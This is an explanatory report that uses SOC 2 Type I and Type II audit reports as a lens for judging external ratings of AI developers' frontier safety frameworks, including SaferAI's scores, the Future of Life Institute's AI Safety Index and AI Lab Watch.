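# SOC 2 Type I and Type II Reports as a Model for Grading AI Safety Frameworks

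## What are SOC 2 reports and AI safety frameworks, and why compare them?

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's report on the controls a company uses to protect the systems and data its customers depend on. A control is a policy, process or technical measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a rule that a manager must approve each new user account. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main professional body for accountants in the United States, introduced the format in 2011. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a stated date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked throughout a stated period.

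An AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI models sets out how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from those models. Several outside organisations now grade developers on these policies. A company can have a well-written policy and not follow it, so the distinction between Type I and Type II SOC 2 reports is useful for examining what these grades cover.

### How SOC 2 works

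The need for SOC 2 comes from outsourcing. A company that hands its payroll or data storage to another firm still answers to its own customers, shareholders and regulators for how that firm does the work. Sometimes the company can check the work from the outside. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), Chris Halterman, who chaired the AICPA task force responsible for this area, gave the example of a company that pays a contractor to mail sales brochures and can compare the contractor's figures with the bills for printing and postage. A health care provider that sends patient data to a contractor for analysis has no comparable check on how well the contractor protects privacy, so it has to rely on controls it can barely monitor. A cloud company with thousands of customers also couldn't let each of them send inspectors, who would become a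 security risk to all the others.

Before 2011, such customers mostly relied on what the service firm chose to tell them, often a list of controls or a page of frequently asked questions. Firms had no agreed criteria for what a description should contain or for judging the quality of the controls. Accountants had an older report, SAS 70, which was meant for controls that affect a customer's financial statements, but customers kept asking for it to cover other matters.

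In a SOC 2 examination the service firm's management moves first. It decides which of its services the report will cover, and under which of five headings, the trust services categories:

- security, meaning protection against unauthorised access and damage;
- availability, meaning that the system is up and usable when the company has promised it will be;
- processing integrity, meaning that the system processes data completely and accurately;
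- confidentiality, meaning the protection of information the company has undertaken to keep confidential;
- privacy, meaning the proper handling of personal information from collection to destruction.

If a payroll firm picks only security and processing integrity, readers of its report get no opinion on privacy, however sensitive the personal information the firm handles.

Management then writes a description of the system, meaning its people, procedures and data as well as its hardware and software. Management attaches a signed assertion that the description is fair, that the controls were suitably designed and, for a Type II report, that they operated effectively throughout the period. The accountant examines the same matters and gives an independent opinion on them. So the company commits itself in writing before the accountant reports, and a reader can compare the two statements.

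In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the AICPA (2022) explained that its criteria concern outcomes: an organisation identifies its objectives and the threats to them, then designs controls that reduce the risks to an acceptable level. The accountant has no master list of required controls, and the company sets much of the standard it is judged against. According to *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, an explanatory table for users of these reports, the accountant uses the AICPA's criteria to judge whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company met its service commitments and system requirements. Two cloud companies can therefore have quite different controls and both receive a favourable opinion.

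A SOC 2 examination ends in a report containing an opinion, which the customer is supposed to read. It does not end in a certificate, though people often call companies "SOC 2 certified". Companies can be certified under another information security standard, ISO 27001, as the AI developer Anthropic is. The AICPA also created a shorter report for the general public, SOC 3, which a company may post on its website as a seal. The full SOC 2 report goes only to people who know enough about the system to interpret it, including current and prospective customers, business partners and regulators. Halterman said the report was restricted because other readers might misunderstand it.

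### What a safety framework is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safety frameworks as documents about how a developer plans to evaluate, monitor and control its most advanced models before and during deployment. Most frameworks cover a short list of dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and highly autonomous AI systems.

The core of a typical framework is an if-then commitment. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the developer will put a certain safeguard in place before going further. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reproduces an example from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI rates a model "High" for biological and chemical risk if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical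 background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could have got from the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk, and to apply appropriate security controls during development.

For that commitment to mean anything, the company has to take several steps, most of which an accountant would recognise as controls. Staff have to test the model hard enough to show what it can really do. Somebody has to compare the results with the threshold, which leaves room for judgement because "meaningful" help is not a number. Engineers have to build the safeguards and check that they hold up against people trying to get round them. Then, before the launch, somebody with the authority to delay it has to decide whether the risk is now small enough.

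METR found in December 2025 that nine of the twelve AI safety frameworks then in existence used capability thresholds; those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not. All twelve made some commitment on safeguards at deployment, but only eight set conditions for halting a model's development.

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024, days before the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, each agreeing to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more companies signed later. Seven of today's frameworks first appeared in February 2025, according to the list of versions in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which was compiled from company websites and web archives.

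By Zhu's count, twelve developers had published frameworks as of September 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Researchers gave the same number in May 2025, so the spread of frameworks to new companies has stalled. But seven of the twelve companies have issued at least one revised version, and METR's online index, *Published company policies*, shows Anthropic's policy at version 3.4, so anyone who checks a developer against its framework has to say which version they mean.

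That leaves eight signatories of the Seoul commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier edition of the index, lists six that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some important developers never signed. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, found no published framework at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. In July 2026 it still recommended that Z.ai and Mistral publish full frameworks.

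In November 2026, staff of Z.ai and the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI set out how developers should manage risks from models whose parameters anyone can download (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). The document is not counted as a thirteenth because it is guidance for developers in general, and Z.ai does not state in it what Z.ai itself will do.

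AI safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have taken up similar approaches.

### The document and the conduct

Anyone can read OpenAI's threshold for biological risk, but it doesn't show whether staff finished their tests before the company set a launch date, or whether an executive overruled the result. Outsiders are in a similar position to the health care provider dealing with its contractor, and they too can check some things. For example, a researcher can ask a released model dangerous questions and see whether it refuses. But outsiders can't see sign-offs, internal test results, or the security around the model's parameters.

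Developers publish reports on individual models, with test results and a description of the safeguards. These reports help, but the developer decides what goes into them, so in SOC 2 terms they are closer to management's assertion than to the accountant's opinion.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap as one between the people who carry out a framework and practically everyone else. That group includes the public, governments, customers and rival developers, as well as the company's own board, senior managers and employees who work on other projects. A board member may know little more than an outsider about whether the evaluation team had enough time. SOC 2 reports are similar in that their intended readers include the service firm's own management.

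A SOC 2 report contains detailed evidence of a company's conduct, but only a restricted group of readers can see it. AI safety frameworks are public, but by their nature they state what a company intends to do, so publishing more or longer ones would not give the public evidence of what companies actually do.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish two kinds of check. A compliance review assesses whether a developer follows its own safety framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework, as the developer carries it out, is enough to keep the risk acceptable. A developer can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, does so every time, and keeps perfect records, but has set its threshold so high that a model would have to design a new pathogen unaided before any safeguard applied. It would pass a compliance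 review and ought to fail an adequacy review. A second developer might have a sensible threshold but skip the tests when a competitor's launch is near. A compliance review that looked at the test records should catch this, but an adequacy review confined to the framework's text would miss it. Homewood and colleagues use the word "review" because "audit" usually implies a more formal procedure and a higher level of assurance, meaning more confidence in the conclusion.

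The distinction between Type I and Type II reports corresponds poorly to the one between adequacy and compliance. When accountants assess the design of controls, they judge whether the controls would achieve their objectives if they worked. This is a question about adequacy, but the company has largely set those objectives itself. If a developer's objective tolerates too much risk, controls that are suitable for reaching it do not make the risk acceptable. A Type II report also covers more than compliance, because it includes an opinion on the design of the controls as well as their operation.

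The difference between reading a policy and testing conduct will soon matter in practice. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December 2026 SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place, so an auditor who starts on time may have to wait a month for the standards.

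For now, the public has only ratings. The Future of Life Institute's highest overall grade in July 2026 was a C+, for Anthropic, and its panel worked from public material and companies' survey answers. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) scores the twelve frameworks themselves. Zhu observes that all existing assessments of frameworks score them at a single moment. A Type I report also covers a single date, but it requires that the controls actually be in place then, and it is not obvious that someone working mainly from published documents can establish that. The comparison therefore raises the questions of whether today's ratings amount to Type I assessments and what evidence, access and length of time a reviewer would need to produce the equivalent of a Type II report.

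## What do Type I and Type II reports each establish?

Type I and Type II reports have the same main parts, but each part covers more in a Type II report. SOC 2 auditors follow AICPA standards and a long AICPA guide. The parallel international standard, *ISAE 3402, Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2010), is easier to read and provides for the same two types of report. It formally applies to controls that affect customers' financial statements. Auditors using it judge controls against "control objectives" that the company lists, whereas SOC 2 auditors use the company's service commitments and the AICPA's criteria.

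| Part of the report | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the system | As it stood on the stated date | As it stood throughout the stated period, with relevant changes |
| Management's assertion | The description is fair and the controls were suitably designed | The same, and the controls operated effectively |
| Auditor's opinion | Covers the description and the design | Covers the description, the design and the operation |
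| Tests of operation | None, and the auditor states this | A list of the tests and their results |

A payroll company, for example, might keep its customers' salary records in one system. The company states in its description that, in the last week of each quarter, the head of operations reviews the list of everyone with access and marks those who no longer need it, and the IT team then removes those accounts within five working days. Quarterly access reviews are common because people change jobs or leave without anyone closing their accounts.

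### Is the description true?

The auditor starts with the description of the system. Under ISAE 3402, it has to cover the services, the procedures and records behind them, the controls, and how the system deals with significant events. It must not omit or distort relevant information, but it can leave out details that would help a reader get around the controls.

A Type I auditor must find out whether the company has put in place the controls it describes. In the Journal of Accountancy, Halterman explained that a fairly presented description matches what exists, so a company that describes a control it doesn't have has written an unfair description. To check this, ISAE 3402 requires the auditor to watch people at work and inspect records as well as interview staff. Older American standards have a separate phrase for putting controls in place. In *AS 2601*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight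 Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States, distinguishes whether controls were suitably designed from whether the company had "placed" them "in operation" by a specific date.

Auditors typically check this with a walk-through, tracing one case through the process from start to finish. The audit firm Linford & Co, in its *SOC Audit Examination Overview*, treats walk-throughs and the evaluation of design as a single phase. The accounting firm CLA says in *Your Guide to SOC Reports for Service Organizations* that a Type I report follows a series of tests confirming that the company implemented the controls as designed.

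Suppose the payroll company wants a Type I report as of 30 April 2025. The auditor asks for the March access review and looks at the marked-up list the head of operations used. The auditor then picks one marked employee, finds the IT team's record of removing the account, and checks in the live system that the account is gone. It also makes sense to ask how the company produced the list, because the review would be nearly worthless if the list left out the administrators' accounts.

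If the auditor finds that a control in the description isn't in place, the AICPA's guide allows the auditor to ask management to delete it, according to the extracts in Unified Compliance's *Determine if the audit assertion's in scope controls are reasonable*. A company that leaves the control in risks a qualified opinion, which is favourable but states a reservation. ISAE 3402 includes a sample qualified opinion for a company that says it uses operator numbers and passwords to keep unauthorised people out of its system. The auditor asks staff, watches them work, and finds that applications A and B have these protections but C and D don't. An auditor could discover this in a single visit, without testing anything over a period.

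In practice, auditors are less strict about a control that the company hasn't yet had to use. The payroll company, for example, may have a procedure for telling customers about a data breach but never have had a breach. Micah Spieler, in *Attestation of non-occurrence*, a help page from the compliance software company Strike Graph, advises that a Type I auditor should generally accept a policy, procedure or technical setting that shows what would happen if the event occurred. The company can add a text file stating that no breach has occurred so far. A Type I examination of such a control can therefore consist of reading documents, though the auditor still decides whether they are enough.

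### Would the controls work?

To assess suitability of design, the auditor identifies the risks to the company's objectives and matches each one to the controls meant to address it. The auditor then judges whether those controls, if operated as described, would give reasonable assurance (high but not absolute confidence) that the company would achieve its objectives.

The access review would not be enough on its own, because an employee who left the day after the March review could keep a working account until the end of June. So the auditor would look for another control, such as a rule that the IT team closes an account on the employee's last day. With that rule, the quarterly review is needed only to catch accounts that IT forgot and people who moved to a different job inside the company. Under the AICPA's guide, as extracted by Unified Compliance, the auditor evaluates controls together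 when they are suitable only in combination.

Some designs would fail even if everyone followed them. In another sample opinion in ISAE 3402, a company does not require changes to its application programs to be tested first, or to be approved by someone independent of the people making them. Its programmers could follow the procedure and still put a faulty or dishonest change into use. The auditor therefore qualifies the opinion on design, and evidence that people followed the procedure would not change that.

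Under ISAE 3402, the auditor must also evaluate whether the company's stated objectives are reasonable in the circumstances, and may consider whether they are complete and whether the company or an outside body chose them. This stops a company from listing only trivial objectives, but it's a modest check because "reasonable" refers to the common needs of customers and their auditors, and the auditor doesn't set a level of acceptable risk for society.

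In a Type I report, the auditor states that they performed no procedures on the operating effectiveness of the controls and express no opinion on it. According to the explanatory material in ISAE 3402, meeting the design criteria does not in itself give any assurance that the company achieved its objectives.

Automated controls are a partial exception. Seeing a manual control in place on one day gives an auditor no evidence about other days, but software does the same thing each time until somebody changes it. Under ISAE 3402, an auditor who has examined how an automated control works and tested the controls over program changes can count that work as evidence of operation. So the work behind a Type I report provides much of the evidence a Type II report needs for a rule that locks an account after ten wrong passwords, but not for the access review, which depends on the head of operations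 remembering to do it.

KPMG's *SOC reporting benchmarking* (2024), which covers more than 400 reports issued between 2021 and 2023, found that manual controls accounted for 89% of the exceptions, or control failures, in tests of operating effectiveness. That share may partly reflect how many controls companies run by hand. System access accounted for 17% of exceptions, so a missed access review is a fairly typical finding.

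### Testing a period

An ISAE 3402 report on whether a company's controls operated as described must also include an opinion on their design. An auditor who doesn't know whether a control would achieve anything can't conclude much from the fact that it operated. Auditors can report on operation alone under other standards, but they can't call the result a Type II report.

Management chooses the period a Type II report covers. ISAE 3402 reports ordinarily cover at least six months, and if the period is shorter the auditor may explain why. SOC 2 had no generally accepted minimum when Halterman described it in 2011, and the periods still vary. OneTrust's *2025 SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) covers a full year, from October 2024 to September 2025. The travel company ATPI's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers three months, from December 2024 to February 2025. A quarterly access review would happen once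 in three months, so an auditor could issue a Type II report after seeing that control operate a single time, which is hardly more than a Type I walk-through of it.

Auditors have four main procedures for testing whether a control operated:

- inquiry, meaning asking the people who run the control how they do it;
- observation, meaning watching them do it;
- inspection, meaning examining records, settings and documents;
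- reperformance, meaning carrying out the control again independently and comparing the result.

The auditor must always combine inquiry with other procedures to find out how staff applied the control, how consistently they applied it, and who did so. For the access review, inspection would mean reading each quarter's marked list, and reperformance might mean comparing the personnel department's list of leavers with the accounts in the system. If the head of operations had handed the June review to a trainee who didn't know what access each job requires, the paperwork could look perfect, but the control would still have failed because the trainee lacked the competence and authority to operate it.

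Some controls, such as a receptionist checking visitors' badges by eye, leave no record for an auditor to inspect later. ISAE 3402 says auditors may have to test such controls at various times during the period, so an auditor hired after the period ends may be too late to test them.

Before testing a control, the auditor needs its population, meaning every occasion on which the control should have operated during the period. The company usually supplies this list, which can leave gaps. For example, a company may require IT to close accounts on an employee's last day. If the IT team compiles the population from its own closure records, the list will omit the people whose accounts it forgot to close. The auditor should use the personnel department's list of leavers instead. Schellman, an audit firm, tells clients that under the AICPA's 2022 guidance auditors may ask how the company generated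 a piece of evidence and may check that nobody modified it afterwards.

The auditor then decides how much of the population to test. Under ISAE 3402, testing every item may suit a control that operates infrequently, for example quarterly, so the payroll company's auditor would examine all four access reviews. For a control that runs hundreds of times a year, such as closing leavers' accounts, the auditor normally takes a sample in which every item has a chance of selection and uses it to draw a conclusion about the rest. For a monthly or weekly control, the auditor may also hand-pick items, but the results then apply only to those items. The sample size depends partly on how often the control operates and how many failures the auditor expects.

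Two further rules make the testing stricter. A selected item counts as a failure if the auditor can't test it, for example because the company has lost the record, and no suitable alternative test exists. Good results from earlier years don't allow the auditor to test less this year, although bad ones may be a reason to test more.

### One missed review

Now suppose the payroll company wants a Type II report for the whole of 2025. The auditor asks for the four access reviews and receives only those for March, June and December. The September review wasn't done because the head of operations left in August and the successor didn't know it was part of the job.

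The auditor doesn't write this up as an exception straight away. As Schellman describes the process, the auditor first looks into whether further information could supply the missing evidence, and only then confirms the exception and settles its wording. Perhaps somebody else did the review and filed the list in the wrong place. If nobody did, the section on tests and results might contain entries like these:

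| Control | Auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The head of operations reviews system access each quarter | Inspected the records of all four reviews; compared the lists with the accounts in the system; checked the removal of marked accounts | Exception: the company carried out no review for the third quarter. No exceptions in the other three quarters |
| IT closes an employee's account on the last working day | Inspected the closure records for a sample of 25 of the year's 110 leavers | No exceptions |

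The auditor has to investigate the nature and cause of the exception and decide what follows from it. A few failures may fall within the rate the auditor expected and can accept. Otherwise, the auditor may need to test the control further or test other controls that serve the same objective, or may already have enough evidence to conclude that the control did not operate effectively. In this case, the auditor has checked all four access reviews due in 2025 and found that the company missed one. There are no more reviews to test, and it would be hard to say that the control operated effectively throughout the year. But the auditor can still check whether the company kept former employees out of the system by other means, and the sample of leavers suggests that it did.

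Under ISAE 3402, the auditor must report exceptions even after concluding that the company achieved the objective, and must state their number and nature and the amount of testing that found them. Auditors normally leave out immaterial matters, but they can't leave out exceptions, because a failure that matters little to most customers may matter a great deal to one. For example, a customer whose own payroll manager moved to a rival in July would want to know about the September review.

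Management can respond to exceptions in a section for other information, like the one at the end of OneTrust's report. The payroll company might write that two people now share responsibility for the review and that both get a calendar reminder. The auditor reads this section for inconsistencies with the rest of the report and can ask the company to remove promotional claims it can't substantiate, but doesn't test whether the fix works. To find that out, a reader has to wait for the next Type II report.

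### The auditor's opinion

The auditor could reasonably give an unqualified opinion (a favourable one without reservations) despite the missed review, if the company closed leavers' accounts on time and the December review found nobody with inappropriate access. A reader who looked only at the opinion would not learn of the missed review.

Suppose instead that the December review found nine former employees with working accounts, some of which had stayed open since July. Then the last-day rule also failed, and no control caught the failure for months. The auditor would probably qualify the opinion, stating that the controls operated effectively except for those over access by former employees. If a breach had occurred through one of those accounts and management disclosed it in the description, the auditor would likely trace it to controls that were badly designed or did not work, according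 to the AICPA's guide as quoted by Unified Compliance.

An adverse opinion is worse. The auditor gives one when the problems are so serious and widespread that the description as a whole is misleading or the controls overall were ineffective. An auditor who can't get enough evidence to form an opinion disclaims one. ISAE 3402 requires a disclaimer if management refuses to confirm in writing that it gave the auditor all the relevant information and agreed access.

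The Cloud Security Alliance's *Can You Fail a SOC 2 Examination* points out that, strictly speaking, a company can't fail one, because the outcome is an opinion rather than a mark. The article lists four reasons for a modified or qualified opinion: an unfair description, unsuitable design, controls that did not operate effectively over the period, and insufficient evidence.

Sample opinions in ISAE 3402 illustrate the last two with the same control, an automated reconciliation of loan payments. In one version, a programming error stopped the reconciliation between two dates. The company corrected the program, and the auditor's tests indicated that the reconciliation worked from then on. The auditor names the dates and qualifies the opinion for that period only. In the other version, a computer error deleted the records of the reconciliation. The control may have worked, but the auditor cannot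 tell and qualifies the opinion for lack of evidence. A developer or payroll firm that keeps poor records can therefore receive a qualified opinion even if it followed its own rules.

A company can't simply narrow the examination to avoid a bad result. If it asks to drop an objective midway because the auditor is likely to modify the opinion, the auditor may not treat that as a reasonable justification.

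### Controls that did not run, and controls that changed

The payroll company's breach procedure requires it to notify customers within three days. In a year without breaches, a Type II auditor can assess the procedure's design but has no instance to test. The auditor normally lists the control, notes that nothing happened during the period that called for it, and gives no conclusion on whether it operated effectively. This is different from the missed September review, which was due but which the company didn't do. It's also different from a clean test result, though a reader skimming the table of tests could easily mistake "no occurrences" for "no exceptions".

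The auditor must verify that there was no occasion to use the control. A company's statement that it had no breaches is only an assertion, so the auditor would want to check the incident log and perhaps customer complaints. Otherwise a company that kept quiet about a breach would get the same report entry as one that had none.

A control can also operate just outside the period a report covers. For example, a company might test once a year, in November, whether it can restore its data from backups, but have a report covering December to February. According to BDO's *Navigating changes to the SOC 2 guide* (2022), the AICPA's October 2022 update to the guide added guidance on periodic controls that operated before the period began. The factors in Unified Compliance's extracts include whether the system has since changed in ways that might make the control less effective, and whether the control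 runs often enough to meet the company's commitments. The November test is therefore relevant, but less so if the company moved to a new database in December.

Companies also replace controls mid-period. If the payroll company switched on 1 July from the quarterly review to an automated monthly comparison of accounts with personnel records, its Type II description should include the change. To cover the whole year, the auditor needs evidence about the quarterly review through June and the automated comparison from July. ISAE 3402 encourages auditors to include exceptions in a control even if the company has since removed that control from its description. A Type I report dated 31 December would contain only the automated comparison, so its reader might not learn how the company managed access in the spring.

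### Suppliers, customers and the months after

The payroll company rents its servers from a cloud provider, whose staff could in principle copy the disks. Such a supplier is a subservice organisation, which *What's New With SOC 2*, by the accounting firm KSM, describes as a vendor whose controls are necessary, together with the company's own, for the company to meet its commitments. The firm that cleans the payroll company's offices probably doesn't qualify, though KSM calls the wording of the test "very subjective".

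The company can deal with such a supplier in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the description and the auditor's work also cover the supplier's controls. This generally requires that the two companies be related or that their contract provide for it, and a large cloud provider is unlikely to let in every customer's auditor. Under the carve-out method, the description names the services the supplier performs, but the auditor does not examine the supplier's controls. The auditor still considers whether the company's own controls would be enough when combined with those it expects the supplier to have. The auditor also tests how the company monitors the supplier, which may mean no more than reading the supplier's own SOC 2 report. A careful customer of the payroll company needs to read the supplier's report too, and check that the periods of the two reports overlap.

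Customers also have duties, which accountants call complementary user entity controls. Each customer of the payroll company has a few employees who log in to approve the monthly salary run. When one of them leaves, only the customer knows, and neither the last-day rule nor the quarterly review will catch the account unless the customer tells the payroll company. The description has to identify duties like this. The auditor then states that the company's objectives depend on customers carrying out these duties, and that the audit did not evaluate how they do so. A customer that ignores this part of a favourable report may still be exposed to the risk it was reading the report to rule out.

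The report also goes out of date. An auditor whose examination covers 2025 might sign the report in mid-February 2026. Under ISAE 3402, the auditor must ask management about any event since the end of the period that could significantly affect the report, and must disclose such an event if the company doesn't. After signing, the auditor has no obligation to do further work. A customer who reads the report in September 2026 has no test results for the preceding eight months. Companies often cover the gap with a "bridge letter" from management stating that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has examined that statement.

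### What a reader may infer

A customer who receives the Type I report of 30 April 2025 can infer that the payroll company had an access review, that an independent accountant traced a case through it, and that it would work alongside the last-day rule if people followed both. This has some value, particularly for a new company that has no record to test yet. But the report gives the customer no reason to believe that the company did its review the previous December or would do the next one. The head of operations was still there in April, and nothing the auditor saw would have revealed that the review depended on one person's memory.

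The reader of the Type II report can infer that the company did three of its four reviews in 2025, see which one it missed, and weigh that against the evidence that IT closed departing employees' accounts on time. The reader can also judge the lapse more harshly than the auditor did. A company that loses track of a control whenever a manager resigns may well have other controls with the same weakness, and a customer might ask about that before renewing the contract.

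Even so, a Type II report provides evidence of how controls worked in practice only for those the auditor had a chance to test. If the payroll company had no breach in 2025, its customers learn only that it has a plausible procedure for handling one, which they could have learned from a Type I report.

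## Are current external ratings of AI developers Type I assessments?

None of the main ratings of AI developers is a Type I assessment. An accountant issuing a Type I report must confirm that the controls a company describes are in place, but the people who rate AI developers see very little nonpublic information. Some ratings come closer than others, and they also cover a few things that a Type I report leaves out.

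SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in AI risk management, scores only the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on a much wider range of evidence, including how their models behave after release. AI Lab Watch, a one-person project, also covered a wide range of evidence until its author stopped maintaining it in September 2025.

### SaferAI's scores for the frameworks

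Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from an earlier SaferAI-linked proposal, by Campos and colleagues, that adapts risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification, meaning how the developer finds out what could go wrong, including dangers that nobody has listed yet;
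- risk analysis and evaluation, meaning how much risk the developer will accept and what measurements would show that a model has reached the limit;
- risk treatment, meaning the safeguards and the checks on whether they work;
- risk governance, meaning who makes the decisions and who oversees them.

On each criterion, a framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the matter and 10% if it only acknowledges it. It gets 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for comprehensive detail and 100% for the highest possible standard. A developer that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will". The definition of 90% refers to implementation that "appears complete". This could mislead a reader, because the scorers read only the frameworks, so they could tell whether a developer describes a complete process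 but not whether its staff carry it out.

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a sheet of earlier scores on the same kind of criteria, shows the arithmetic most clearly. In July 2025 xAI had 90% for stating in words how much risk it would accept, 75% for stating it partly in numbers and 50% for stating it fully in numbers. Those three scores count equally, and their average, about 71%, makes up 80% of the score for setting a risk tolerance. The other 20% is for having a process to decide on the tolerance, where xAI got 0%, so its risk tolerance score was 57%. That score makes up 35% of the score for its group of criteria, and the group makes up a quarter of the total. With those weights, a developer that went from 0% to 100% on stating its tolerance fully in numbers would raise its overall score by about 2.3 percentage points.

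xAI's lead on this point didn't last. In the later study, Stelling and colleagues put every developer below 25% for defining a risk tolerance. xAI had replaced its draft framework with a final version in August 2025, which may explain the fall, and a reader who still had the July sheet would have been looking at scores for a superseded document.

Anthropic scored 34% overall, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%, and no developer reached 50% in any of the four groups. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54% by taking the best score any developer achieved on each criterion and applying the usual weights. The gap between the ceiling and the median was widest for risk governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. One interpretation they offer is that developers can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for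 analysing the risks of frontier AI may still need to be invented.

The peer ceiling is a good answer to a developer that calls a particular commitment impractical, since a competitor has already made it. It is weaker evidence that one company could make all of the best commitments at once, because none has tried. It also measures only what companies have written down, so an excellent commitment raises the ceiling even if the developer ignores it.

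SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered everything a company published, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. It later rated only frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. A framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, whereas a paper may describe something done only once. Large companies publish much more than small ones, which could give them an unfair advantage. And reports on individual models vary in depth, even when they come from the same company.

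They illustrate the first reason with Anthropic's 2022 description of open-ended red-teaming, in which people attack a model without a fixed list of dangers to look for. If Anthropic's current framework doesn't mention the practice, outsiders can't tell whether the company still does it, so SaferAI gives no credit. This rule is reasonable for someone who has only documents. An auditor would follow up on the 2022 paper by asking staff whether they still do this testing and looking for recent records.

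The scope also limits what readers can learn from a score. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a developer with strong practices and little documentation, and overrate one with detailed commitments and poor follow-through. They say outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent auditing. They also say their criteria assess whether a framework describes the required processes, not whether those processes are any good. A developer could score well even if its capability thresholds are too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or if it promises an outside audit and then chooses an incompetent auditor.

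SaferAI's scores may also be out of date. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, after the assessment closed. SaferAI also keeps ratings on a website, which it last updated in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute, so the study's percentages may not be SaferAI's latest.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

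- risk assessment (six indicators), such as tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release;
- current harms (nine), such as results on safety benchmarks, major incidents and military use;
- safety frameworks (four), which are the same four groups that SaferAI uses;
- existential safety (four), meaning plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities;
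- governance and accountability (four), most of them about whistleblowing;
- information sharing (ten), such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, and how it engages with proposed regulation.

The evidence runs up to 3 June 2026. Most of it is public: company documents, benchmark results, journalism and assessments by research organisations. The Institute also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey about matters they rarely disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't. It was the first time since the first edition that xAI hadn't answered.

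Staff then arranged the evidence in grading sheets and gave them to seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The experts graded each company from A to F in the domains they knew about, and the Institute averaged their grades for each domain. The overall grade is the average of the six domain grades. A company that raised its safety framework grade from an F to an A would therefore add about 0.67 to its overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0.

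The Institute let each expert weight the indicators within a domain by how important they seemed, which it admits makes the grades less consistent from one expert to another. It gave the experts absolute grading standards, so a company can't earn an A just by being the best of a poor group. No company earned an A. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 2.66, followed by OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01.

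Small differences in these grades don't mean much. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31, a C+, in the Winter 2025 edition. The summer scorecard lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C with a downward arrow, although the text of the same edition still calls it a C+. Between the two editions, the panel gained a member and the current harms domain gained two indicators, and either change could easily account for the 0.03 difference.

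The overall grade is also a poor guide to a company's framework because it covers so much else. For example, the panel criticised Anthropic's military work and Meta's enforcement of an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising the company. The separate grade for frameworks is more useful, but the panel doesn't base it only on the text. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework and still received a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral, which also have no framework, received an F.

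### AI Lab Watch and an unused rubric

Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch listed actions that AI companies could take to improve safety and used public information to score the companies on what they were doing. He replaced an older scorecard with a new version in May 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) said he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

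One reader, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, asked why the site then displayed so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed real information and were better than any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 37% meant and got no answer in the thread. SaferAI at least defines each step of its scale, but its overall percentages are weighted averages of many steps, so it would be hard to say what a company with 34% has that one with 24% lacks without checking the individual criteria.

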